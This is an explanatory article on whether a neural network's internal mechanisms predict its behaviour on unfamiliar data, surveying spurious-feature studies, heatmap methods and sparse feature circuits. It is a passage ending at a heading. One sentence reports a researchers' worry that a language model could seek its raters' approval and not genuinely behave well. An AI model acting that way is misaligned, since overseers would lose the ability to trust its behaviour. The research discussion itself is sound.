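# Predicting how neural networks behave on unfamiliar data from their internal mechanisms

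## Why good test scores do not settle how a model will behave on new data

A neural network is a computer program that learns its task from examples. Training adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs match the right answers in a set of training data. No programmer writes the rule that the trained network follows, and the rule is hard to read from the weights, of which there are often many millions. Developers therefore judge a network mostly by testing it on examples kept out of training and counting how many it gets right. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, also want to examine the rule itself, and some hope to use it to predict how the network will behave when the data change.

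In an invented example, a collection of photographs contains equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, and 95% of the photographs show waterbirds against water or landbirds against land. One classifier has learned what the birds look like and gets 95% right on any background. Another uses only the background and answers "waterbird" wherever there is water. It also gets 95% right on fresh photographs from the same collection, because the background matches the bird in 95% of them.

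| Test photographs | Birds on a matching background | Accuracy of the bird classifier | Accuracy of the background classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Random backgrounds | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| Mostly wrong backgrounds | 5% | 95% | 5% |

The scores in the first row can't be used to predict those in the other two. The errors in the original collection are more informative, because the background classifier fails on every mismatched photograph there, but someone has to think of sorting the photographs by background to notice this.

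In this example, photographs from the same collection are in-distribution (ID) data, which come from the same source as the training data. Photographs with random or wrong backgrounds are out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which differ systematically from the training data. A distribution shift is the change from the training data to the data a model is later given. Held-out evaluation tests a model on ID examples kept out of training, while a stress test uses inputs altered or chosen to expose a suspected weakness. The background is a spurious feature because it goes with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it.

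Some spurious features come from the world, such as water in pictures of waterbirds, which live near water. Others come from how people gathered the data, such as the watermark that one image classifier used to recognise horses. A model shows Clever Hans behaviour when it relies on a spurious feature to give right answers on familiar data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that the original Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but relied on his questioners' facial expressions.

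*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a real version of the bird collection, the Waterbirds dataset. The researchers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them on to new backgrounds, which matched the bird in 95% of the training images. They then trained one network to minimise its average error and another to minimise its error on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, both with a strong penalty on large weights. The two networks had similar average accuracy, 95.7% and 96.6% when weighted to the proportions of the training data, but their worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination each did worst on, was 21.3% and 84.6%. A third network, trained to minimise average error with an ordinary penalty, had the highest average accuracy, 97.3%, but a worst-group accuracy of only 60.0%, so choosing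 by average accuracy could pick the wrong network.

### Transferability and the asthma rule

A held-out score can also mislead when the model has learned something true. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed researchers' reasons for wanting interpretable models and found that people ask for interpretations when test accuracy does not capture what matters to them in use. One of these reasons is transferability. Developers usually split one pool of data at random into training and test sets, and measure generalisation by the gap between the two scores. In use, though, conditions change. People also game models, for example by requesting a higher credit limit to improve their credit score. Using a model can also change the outcomes it predicts.

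Lipton's example of a model whose use changes the outcomes it predicts comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. On one dataset, its AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor) was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler model. A less accurate system, which learned readable rules from the same kind of records, produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

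Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often in the records, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked. A model that predicted lower risk for these patients would have recommended sending them home, without the care that had kept them alive. The researchers used logistic regression instead of the neural network, since they could correct its weight for asthma by hand.

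A held-out test on the hospital records could not have caught the problem, because the rule holds in those records and following it raises the score. Whether the rule is a fault depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, pointed out that an insurer that sets money aside for the care of survivors would want the asthma effect in its model.

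The case is weaker evidence for looking inside neural networks than it may seem, because nobody examined the network's internals. The researchers found the rule in a different model and were certain that the network had learned it too. They rejected the network because they feared it had learned other such patterns that they could not see. The fear had some basis. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more readable kind of model to the records of 14,199 patients. This model adds up a separate curve for each patient attribute and a few terms for pairs of attributes. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above logistic regression at 0.843. It also linked a history of chest pain to lower risk, a pattern that the old rule-based system had missed.

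A purely behavioural test could easily have exposed the asthma effect by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the predicted risks. The test would not change anyone's treatment, but someone would first have to suspect a problem with how the model treats asthma.

### Underspecification

In the pneumonia data the misleading pattern improves the score, so any accurate model will tend to pick it up. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure and describe another problem that can arise even when the data and the intended use do not conflict in this way. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models with equally good held-out performance. The procedure then determines ID accuracy but not OOD behaviour, which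 depends on which of these models a training run happens to produce.

Their simplest illustration is a model of an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D the number of days an infection lasts. In the early weeks, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people I grows as

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) · I.

Early case counts therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. Both pairs fit the first weeks equally well, but the share of the population infected at the peak is about 30% with the first pair and under 5% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues show two such fits whose predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

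They then trained a ResNet-50 image classifier fifty times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They changed only the random seed, the number that determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. Accuracy on held-out photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a network's rank on the ordinary images gave little indication of its rank on the pixelated ones. The drop of about 56 points was common to the fifty networks, and any test on pixelated images would reveal it. Underspecification accounts only for the spread between seeds, which varied considerably from test to test. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points.

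The spread was wider for language models. D'Amour and colleagues trained a hundred versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, to score how similar two sentences are. The versions again differed only in their seeds, and their scores all correlated well with human ratings, at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each version scored a sentence about a profession, such as doctor, as more similar to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. The correlation between these results and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions.

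*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of language models with different seeds drift apart during training, and that those of smaller models never come back together. Even when models behave alike, their internal mechanisms can differ. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that copies of a very small model, Pythia-14M, learned to resolve ambiguous words along much the same path, but the attention heads that mattered most (components that pass information between words) were in different layers. The pneumonia project's inference from the rule-based system to the neural network is reasonable where the data lead every model to learn the same pattern. Otherwise, somebody has to examine or test the particular network that will be used.

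### What researchers look for inside a network

As an input passes through a network, each layer turns it into a list of numbers called activations. A feature is a direction or unit in these activations that represents an identifiable property of the input, such as water in a picture. A circuit is the subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a given behaviour, such as using the water to reach the answer "waterbird". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that researchers want both because features describe activations in isolation, while much of what a model does comes from many components working together across layers.

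To learn whether the activations contain information about water, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether the network uses it, the researcher can try ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average, and see what changes. Another test is activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another input. Suppose the background classifier is processing a picture of a gull in a forest, and the researcher swaps in one activation from a picture of a gull at sea. If the answer changes from "landbird" to "waterbird", that activation helps cause the answer.

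A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is useful when nobody knows which features to look for. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum,

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M,

where the d's are a learned dictionary of directions, more numerous than the dimensions of x, and nearly all of the strengths f are zero for any one input. The researcher inspects the few that remain and tries to name them. Whatever the method, its result needs a check on faithfulness: how closely the explanation, or the circuit run alone, matches what the full model does.

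### The claim and the case against it

The claim at issue is that findings about a network's internal mechanisms predict its out-of-distribution (OOD) behaviour better than held-out tests, stress tests and confidence scores do. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) expresses the hope behind this claim, that researchers could identify the activations that respond in OOD conditions and make the network rely on those instead of on accidents of the training data. The overview lists this among the field's open challenges.

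Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretation can serve as evaluation only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A targeted test must be able to prove a claim wrong, the method must find the same mechanism across runs and under small disturbances, and the claim must state beforehand what the model will do in specified circumstances.

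Their main example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with a masculine article. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that a researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine article. The neuron may represent "doctor", in which case the model infers gender from profession, or "male", in which case the model only expresses the person's gender. ID examples cannot distinguish these interpretations because the two properties always occur together in them. The same gap in the data therefore leaves both the network's OOD behaviour and the researcher's interpretation undetermined, which is a serious difficulty for predicting OOD behaviour from ID data alone.

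Lee and colleagues grade four families of methods against their three standards, and none meets all of them. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two. Concept bottleneck models, which pass their decisions through concepts that experts have labelled, are falsifiable but fail on prediction. Probing is reproducible and gets a "maybe" on the other two. Attention maps, which show how heavily a model weights each part of its input, fail all three. These grades are judgements of the literature and do not come from a common experiment. The concern about reproducibility, at least, has independent support. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that using different examples of the same concept can produce a substantially different circuit.

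The opposing view is that a well-chosen stress test provides the same information with less effort. To check whether a model relies on backgrounds, for example, developers can change the backgrounds and count the errors. *Noise or Signal* (2020) did this for ImageNet objects. In one comparison, accuracy was 89.9% when the background came from the object's own class and 75.6% when it was random. The gap of 14.3 points measures the reliance on backgrounds without any inspection of the model's internals. D'Amour and colleagues also conclude from underspecification that developers should explicitly test every required behaviour that held-out evaluation does not guarantee. They describe three ways: compare accuracy across subgroups, measure accuracy on a shifted dataset, or alter single inputs and see whether the answer changes when it should not. *Trust in AI* (2022) takes the strongest position,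 stating in its subtitle that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while black-box interaction, which means trying inputs and observing outputs, is both necessary and sufficient.

However, a stress test covers only the shift its designer had in mind. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species made up the minority group in Waterbirds. It compared training methods meant to protect the worst group, and most of them lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. One method, PDE, slightly outperformed the others on the original data but dropped by about 34.7% when the minority group shifted.

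The disagreement is therefore about weaknesses that nobody suspects yet. Once somebody suspects that a model relies on the background, a stress test is quicker than interpretability and its result is easier to read. Interpretability is worth the extra effort if it leads researchers to suspect a weakness they would otherwise have missed, or if it lets them predict how the model will behave on inputs that nobody has collected or labelled.

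### Three kinds of prediction

Researchers who predict a model's behaviour from its internals have different goals, and the behavioural method they have to outperform depends on the goal.

An *advance prediction* uses only a model's internals on ID data, before anyone has seen an OOD input. A researcher might study two bird classifiers on the original collection, find that one of them depends on a water feature, and predict that it will do worse when the backgrounds change. Such a prediction should at least beat one based on held-out accuracy, which needs only the same data plus labels. Advance predictions are the most ambitious kind and the most vulnerable to the problem of the doctor neuron.

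A *run-time prediction* uses the model's internals while it runs on unlabelled OOD inputs to estimate whether a particular answer is right, or how many answers in a new batch are. The alternatives to using internals are the model's confidence (the probability it assigns to its own answer) and other ways of estimating OOD accuracy from unlabelled data. A run-time prediction can be made only after the unfamiliar inputs arrive, so it gives a later warning than an advance prediction would, but still before anyone has checked the answers.

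In an *inspect-and-test prediction*, a researcher finds a feature by inspecting a network's internals and predicts a failure from it. The researcher then checks the prediction with a stress test, constructing inputs that should provoke the failure and counting the errors. Inspection contributes the idea for the test, so to show that it was worthwhile, the researcher has to show that people without access to the internals would have been unlikely to think of the same test.

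## An image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) describes an image classifier that recognised horses by an accidental cue, a copyright watermark near the edge of the photograph. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by watching his trainer's reactions.

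The photographs come from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 images that researchers had used for years to compare classifiers. About a fifth of its horse pictures had a watermark from the same horse-themed website at the bottom or bottom left. The watermark appeared in both training and test pictures, so a classifier that used it also scored better on the test pictures.

The classifier that relied on the watermark was a Fisher vector classifier, not a neural network. It describes many small patches of an image by their patterns of light and dark, summarises the patches over the whole image and over seven parts of it, and adds up weighted evidence for each of twenty classes. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared it with a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC photographs. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a classifier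 ranks pictures containing the object above pictures without it.

| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 |
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08 | 88.08 |
| Mean of all twenty classes | 59.99 | 72.12 |

The Fisher vector classifier and the deep network scored almost the same on horses, although the deep network scored 12 points higher on average. A developer who used these scores to look for the Fisher vector classifier's weak classes would not have picked out horses.

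The researchers edited photographs to test whether the watermark mattered. When they removed it from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they added it to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the picture "horse". They edited only a few pictures, but the full test set showed the same pattern. The Fisher vector classifier detected a considerably larger share of the horses in pictures with the watermark than in pictures without it, while the deep network did about equally well on both. The watermark cannot explain the Fisher vector classifier's whole score, since four-fifths of the horse pictures lack it. Many of those pictures show riding competitions, where the classifier relied on the hurdles.

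This is an inspect-and-test prediction because looking at how the classifier reached its answers raised the suspicion that it relied on the watermark, and the edited photographs confirmed it. Lapuschkin and colleagues note that the watermark went unnoticed for almost a decade, and they conclude that analysing a model by observing its behaviour does not work. That conclusion goes too far, since anyone who suspected that the classifier was using the edges of the pictures could have covered them and counted the errors.

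### Relevance propagation

The suspicion came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a classifier's output score among the pixels of the input. It starts from the score f(x) for one class, such as "horse", and works backwards through the layers. Each neuron passes its share of the score, its relevance R, to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

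R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j.

Here z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, typically the activation of i multiplied by the weight of the connection. Each neuron hands on exactly as much relevance as it received, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. At the pixels p this gives the conservation rule,

Σ_p R_p = f(x).

A heatmap displays the pixel values as colours.

Suppose a small network has two inputs, a watermark and a horse, and two neurons, A and B, between the inputs and the output. Neuron A receives 3 from the watermark and 1 from the horse, so its activation is 4. Neuron B receives nothing from the watermark and 2 from the horse, so its activation is 2. The output counts A twice and B once, so the "horse" score is 2 × 4 + 2 = 10. Working backwards from the score, A gets a relevance of 8 and B gets 2. Three-quarters of A's activation came from the watermark,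 so A passes 6 to the watermark and 2 to the horse. B passes its 2 to the horse. The watermark ends up with 6 and the horse with 4, which add up to the score of 10.

Removing the watermark from this example would lower A to 1 and the score to 4, a drop of 6. In larger networks, relevance matches the drop in score less exactly, because neurons can switch on or off when the input changes. High relevance therefore suggests a cause, but an edit is still needed to confirm it.

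For one horse picture, the deep network's heatmap was strongest on the horse and its rider, and the Fisher vector classifier's was strongest on the watermark. For boats, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the water. When the researchers gave it a picture of a shipwreck on land, it labelled the picture "aeroplane", while the deep network still used the wreck's outline as evidence for a boat.

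Heatmaps also revealed an odd strategy in a network that played the Atari game Video Pinball better than people do. The network ignored the flippers and kept the ball in play by nudging the table. Lapuschkin and colleagues expected the strategy to stop working if an update to the game limited nudging.

### Sorting the heatmaps of a whole dataset

Looking through heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a person can easily miss a pattern that occurs in only some of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, which sorts the heatmaps first:

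1. Compute a heatmap for every image of one class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size. The researchers used grids of 20 × 20 cells and found much the same clusters with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.
3. Link each heatmap to the few others most like it, and find the clusters in the resulting network of links. If W is the table of links and D the diagonal table that counts each heatmap's links, the matrix L = D − W has one eigenvalue of zero for every completely separate cluster. Real clusters usually keep a few links to each other, so the sign to look for is a handful of eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.
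4. Inspect examples from each cluster, especially the unusual ones, and decide whether the classifier's strategy makes sense.

The analysis grouped the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horses into four clusters. In one, the heatmaps centred on a horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and similar equipment. The other two centred on the watermark, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. Clustering the photographs themselves gave a single large group, so the heatmaps were needed to separate these cases.

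The analysis also found a fault in the deep network, which had looked sound on horses. This network accepts only square images, so the software that prepared the photographs had added strips that repeated the border pixels. In pictures of aeroplanes the strips were mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to count them as evidence for an aeroplane. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all twenty classes by hand without noticing this. To test the finding, they filled the strips in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, and plain sky blue raised it for pictures without an aeroplane. The network did not depend mainly on the strips, but the researchers warned that it might give many false alarms if used with a camera pointed at the sky.

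Lapuschkin and colleagues also tried a behavioural alternative, comparing two models' scores class by class to find large differences. It picked out birds, dogs and sheep, but none of the three classes with the faults described here. Sorting the horse pictures by their contents was more useful, but it could mislead. The deep network did better on pictures with hurdles, which suggests that it used the hurdles too, but its heatmaps were strongest on the horses and riders, photographed from the front in mid-jump.

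### From pixels to internal features

A heatmap shows where the evidence lies in a picture, but one region can contain several things. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) give the example of a heatmap that covers both a cougar and the wires in front of it. To find out which one a neuron responded to, they altered the image to activate the neuron more strongly, and the change made the wires more prominent.

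They used this technique to search ImageNet for spurious features. They chose a robust network, one trained to keep its answers when an image is changed slightly to mislead it, because neurons in such networks often respond to things that people can recognise. For each of 232 classes, they took the five neurons in the last layer before the output that contributed most to the class score, giving 1,160 pairs of a neuron and a class. For each pair, five crowd workers looked at the five images that activated the neuron most, with heatmaps and altered versions, and judged whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, 1,000 pairs were core, meaning that the neuron responded to the main object, and 160 were spurious. The spurious pairs were spread over 93 classes, and all five neurons were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt".

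Singla and Feizi then tested an ordinary network, ResNet-50, by adding noise to the regions that the neurons had marked. Without the noise, it recognised 95.4% of the pictures of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, cut its accuracy by at least 41.5%, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, cut it by at most 4.6%. Across the dataset, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core ones.

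The noise test shows that a network needs the water to recognise a drake, but not whether it would classify a picture of water alone as a drake. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for spurious features that are enough to make a classifier predict a class when the object is absent, which they call harmful. Their main example is the hummingbird feeder. About 15% of ImageNet's training pictures of hummingbirds show a feeder and another 15% show part of one, while no other class has such feeders. A classifier that predicts "hummingbird" whenever it detects a feeder would therefore lose no accuracy on the held-out test.

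Neuhaus and colleagues searched combinations of neurons instead of single ones. For each class, they multiplied the activations in the last layer before the output by their weights for that class. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these products vary most across the class's training images. The class score becomes a sum,

f(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + α_D(x) + constant,

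in which each α is the contribution of one component. One of the hummingbird components stands for the feeder.

To see what a component responds to, they started from a plain grey image and changed it to make the component's α as large as possible. For each class, they generated such images for 128 components and kept the ten that the network assigned to the class with the most confidence. A researcher then compared each image with five training pictures and their heatmaps, and marked the component as spurious if all of them pointed to something other than the class object. Going through all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. A second person then checked the results, which left 322 spurious components in 233 classes.

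The generated images were also the main test of harm. If such an image shows a feeder and no bird, and the network still classifies it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder alone is probably enough. For 100 of the 322 components, Neuhaus and colleagues also collected real photographs. They sorted the nine million pictures in OpenImages, another collection, by the strength of each component. From the top of each list they chose 75 pictures that two people judged to show the feature without the object, and that at least two of four classifiers assigned to the class anyway. In some of the hummingbird pictures, bees sit on a feeder, and the classifiers labelled them "hummingbird" although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

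These photographs show that the failures happen, but not how often, because the researchers kept only pictures that had already fooled some classifiers. A stricter search gives a rough idea of the frequency for a few features. Among the 625 highest-ranked pictures that the robust network assigned to a class, between 77 (hummingbird) and 179 (freight car, where the feature is graffiti) fooled all four classifiers and did not contain the object. In both searches, the network's internals suggested a weakness to test and helped to find the test pictures.

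Neuhaus and colleagues used the 7,500 photographs to compare classifiers by AUC, which here is the chance that a classifier gives the class a higher probability for a random genuine picture of it than for a random picture with only the spurious feature. A classifier that ignored the feature should score close to 1.

| Classifier | Training | ImageNet accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
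| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| EVA | Other large collections, then ImageNet | 89.8% | 0.919 |

The robust network supplied the components, but every other classifier was also affected, so the training data is largely the cause. The larger version of ImageNet helps partly because it has separate classes for some of the spurious features, including bird feeders. Classifiers first trained without class labels (self-supervised learning) did no better than those first trained on the larger ImageNet.

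More accurate classifiers mostly relied less on spurious features, but when both were trained only on ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L was more accurate than ViT-B and relied more on spurious features. That comparison may be slightly unfair to ConvNeXt-L, because a smaller ConvNeXt was among the four classifiers used to help select the photographs. Because the class score is a sum of components, developers can also subtract a harmful component from it, which is one of several ways to correct a classifier once the artefact is known.

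No search of this kind can be assumed to be complete. Neuhaus and colleagues report that the Salient ImageNet method, applied to all of ImageNet with looser criteria, found 630 spurious features in 357 classes, more than their own method found, but missed the bird feeder and the graffiti.

### Artefacts that nobody suspects

Nobody knows how many spurious features ImageNet contains, so the share that these searches missed is unknown. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, avoided this problem by planting their own artefacts. They trained classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they marked one class with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as spurious if adding the artefact to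 other images made the model switch to the marked class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time for every artefact.

They then tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution produces heatmaps. They used four versions of it, but not relevance propagation. Concept activation measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses, such as "stripes". Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

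Adebayo and colleagues measured the visual similarity between heatmaps, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. With the tag on the hand X-rays, the spurious model's heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81 when compared with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. So the heatmaps reveal a visible artefact to someone who examines an image that contains it. But the normal model's heatmaps scored 0.46 to 0.61, although that model ignored the tag. A highlighted watermark is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it until someone edits the image, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to a user who knew about it.

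The researchers also compared the two models' heatmaps on images without the tag, to imitate a user who does not know what to look for. The similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three of the four methods and 0.75 for the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods would not alert such a user. This is less clear on their own scale, where a similarity below 0.4 means that the heatmaps differed a good deal, but the user could not tell from the difference that a tag was to blame. Concept activation gave a clearer result. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but the scores for other concepts did not reveal the spurious model.

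Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, judged dog-breed classifiers. The researchers warned only some of them about possible spurious signals. Each person rated whether they would recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
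|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations rated the spurious model 3, the middle of the scale, while those who saw only its predictions rated it 4. The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only those who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected the model.

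This is a serious objection to relying on a person to inspect a few explanations, but it applies less to the searches described above. A classifier can learn an artefact only if the training data contain it, so a developer who has those data can also produce heatmaps for the affected images. Spectral relevance analysis does this for a whole class and groups similar heatmaps. In the ImageNet searches, people judged one feature at a time, without having to guess it beforehand. Adebayo and colleagues tested neither approach. Their blurred background is a harder case for both, because a person still has to recognise the artefact when it appears. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their own method may miss signals that have no particular location in the image.

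Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) criticised the similarity measures in a direct reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. In a simulation of the test for a known artefact, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 and ideal heatmaps scored 1.000, so the measure barely distinguished them. They proposed training a second classifier to predict from one explanation whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. The classifier's accuracy shows how much information the explanation contains, and guessing would give 50%.

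Researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on simple computer-generated shapes for each of three artefacts (a small square, a stripe and noise). A separate classifier learned to tell the two kinds of model apart using explanations from 70 of each, and was then tested on explanations from the other 30. On one set of shapes, it was right about 72% to 83% of the time when given heatmaps and 80% to 89% when given influential training images. On the other set, it identified the spurious models from heatmaps at least 98% of the time, even when the image did not contain the artefact and belonged to an unrelated class. People could see no obvious sign of the artefact in those heatmaps.

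The explanations therefore contain the information, at least for simple shapes, but extracting it took 140 models that the researchers had already labelled as spurious or normal for that artefact. A developer who has one model and doesn't suspect a particular artefact has no comparable set of labelled models to train on.

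## Removing gender from a profession classifier with feature circuits

Four-fifths of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC have no watermark, so the dataset contained examples that could expose the fault. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied a harder case, in which the spurious feature accompanies the right answer in every labelled example. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses. With a method they call SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), they then searched the classifier's internals for features unrelated to either profession and removed them. They tested the edited classifier on female professors and male nurses as well.

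Marks and colleagues drew two sets of biographies from Bias in Bios, a dataset that gives each person's profession and gender. The ambiguous set, for training, contains male professors and female nurses. The balanced set, for testing, contains equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

The classifier uses the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with about 70 million weights. For each biography, the researchers took the activations from the output of the model's second-to-last layer and averaged them over all the tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained a linear classifier on these averages without changing the language model.

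On the balanced set, the classifier named the right profession for 61.9% of the biographies. Its gender accuracy, the share of answers that match the person's gender if "professor" counts as "male" and "nurse" as "female", was 87.4%. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% on this measure. Because the four groups are the same size, these figures imply that the classifier was right about 99% of the time on male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of the time on female professors and male nurses. It would have scored nearly 100% on held-out biographies like the training ones.

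Most ways of correcting a classifier need some labelled examples in which the spurious feature doesn't match the right answer. In Waterbirds, 5% of the training pictures are like this, and training for the worst group depends on them. The ambiguous set has none. Marks and colleagues argue that datasets without such examples occur in practice, for instance when the examples of different classes come from different sources. They also worry that if the people giving feedback to a language model approve of exactly the behaviour they want throughout training, a model that behaves well and one that seeks approval would get the same feedback.

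### From activations to a circuit

SHIFT starts by breaking the language model's activations into features. Marks and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on The Pile, a large collection of general text. They trained one SAE for the word embeddings (the model's initial representation of each token) and three for each layer. These three cover the output of the attention heads, the output of the layer's block of neurons, and the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to.

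An SAE's sum of features only approximates an activation, so the researchers make the sum exact by adding an error term ε, which is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. They can then treat the features as parts of the model and change one while leaving the rest as they were. The error terms accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations.

The next step is to find the features that matter to the classifier. Let m be a number computed from its output. The effect of a feature on m is the change that follows when the researcher sets the feature to zero:

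effect = m(feature set to zero) − m(feature as it was).

Measuring this exactly takes a separate run of the model for each feature, and the SAEs up to the classifier's layer contain more than half a million features. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. It takes the gradient of m, the rate at which m changes with a feature's strength f, and multiplies it by the size of the intended change:

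effect ≈ (dm/df) · (0 − f).

A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every feature. To estimate the effect of setting a feature to its value on another input, as in ordinary activation patching, the researcher replaces the 0 with that value.

Suppose m is the classifier's score for "nurse" and a feature for the word "she" has a strength of 4. If the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of strength, attribution patching estimates that removing the feature changes the score by 0.5 × (0 − 4) = −2, which is correct. If the score instead rises by 1 over the first unit of strength and then levels off, removing the feature lowers the score by 1, but attribution patching estimates no change because the gradient at a strength of 4 is zero.

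A version based on integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient over ten evenly spaced strengths:

effect ≈ (average of dm/df at 0, 0.1f, 0.2f, …, 0.9f) · (0 − f).

In the example, the ten strengths are 0, 0.4, 0.8 and so on up to 3.6. The gradient is 1 at the first three and 0 at the other seven, so the average is 0.3 and the estimate is 0.3 × (0 − 4) = −1.2, close to the true value of −1. Marks and colleagues found that plain attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the early parts of the model. They used the integrated-gradients version, which takes more computation but is practical for a small model.

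For SHIFT, m is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct profession, so it rises as the classifier does worse. The researchers added up each feature's effects over the tokens of a biography, averaged these totals over the biographies, and kept the features whose average effect passed a threshold. They estimated the effects of connections between features in a similar way. The resulting circuit had 67 features.

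The researchers also tested their circuits on a grammar task, in which Pythia-70M has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They measured faithfulness as

(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing)),

where "circuit" means that everything outside the circuit is set to its average, and "nothing" means that the whole model is. Here m measures how strongly the model prefers one verb form, and a faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. Circuits of fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The error terms were important, however. Removing those of the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the named features alone do not explain how it chooses the verb.

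### Judging the features

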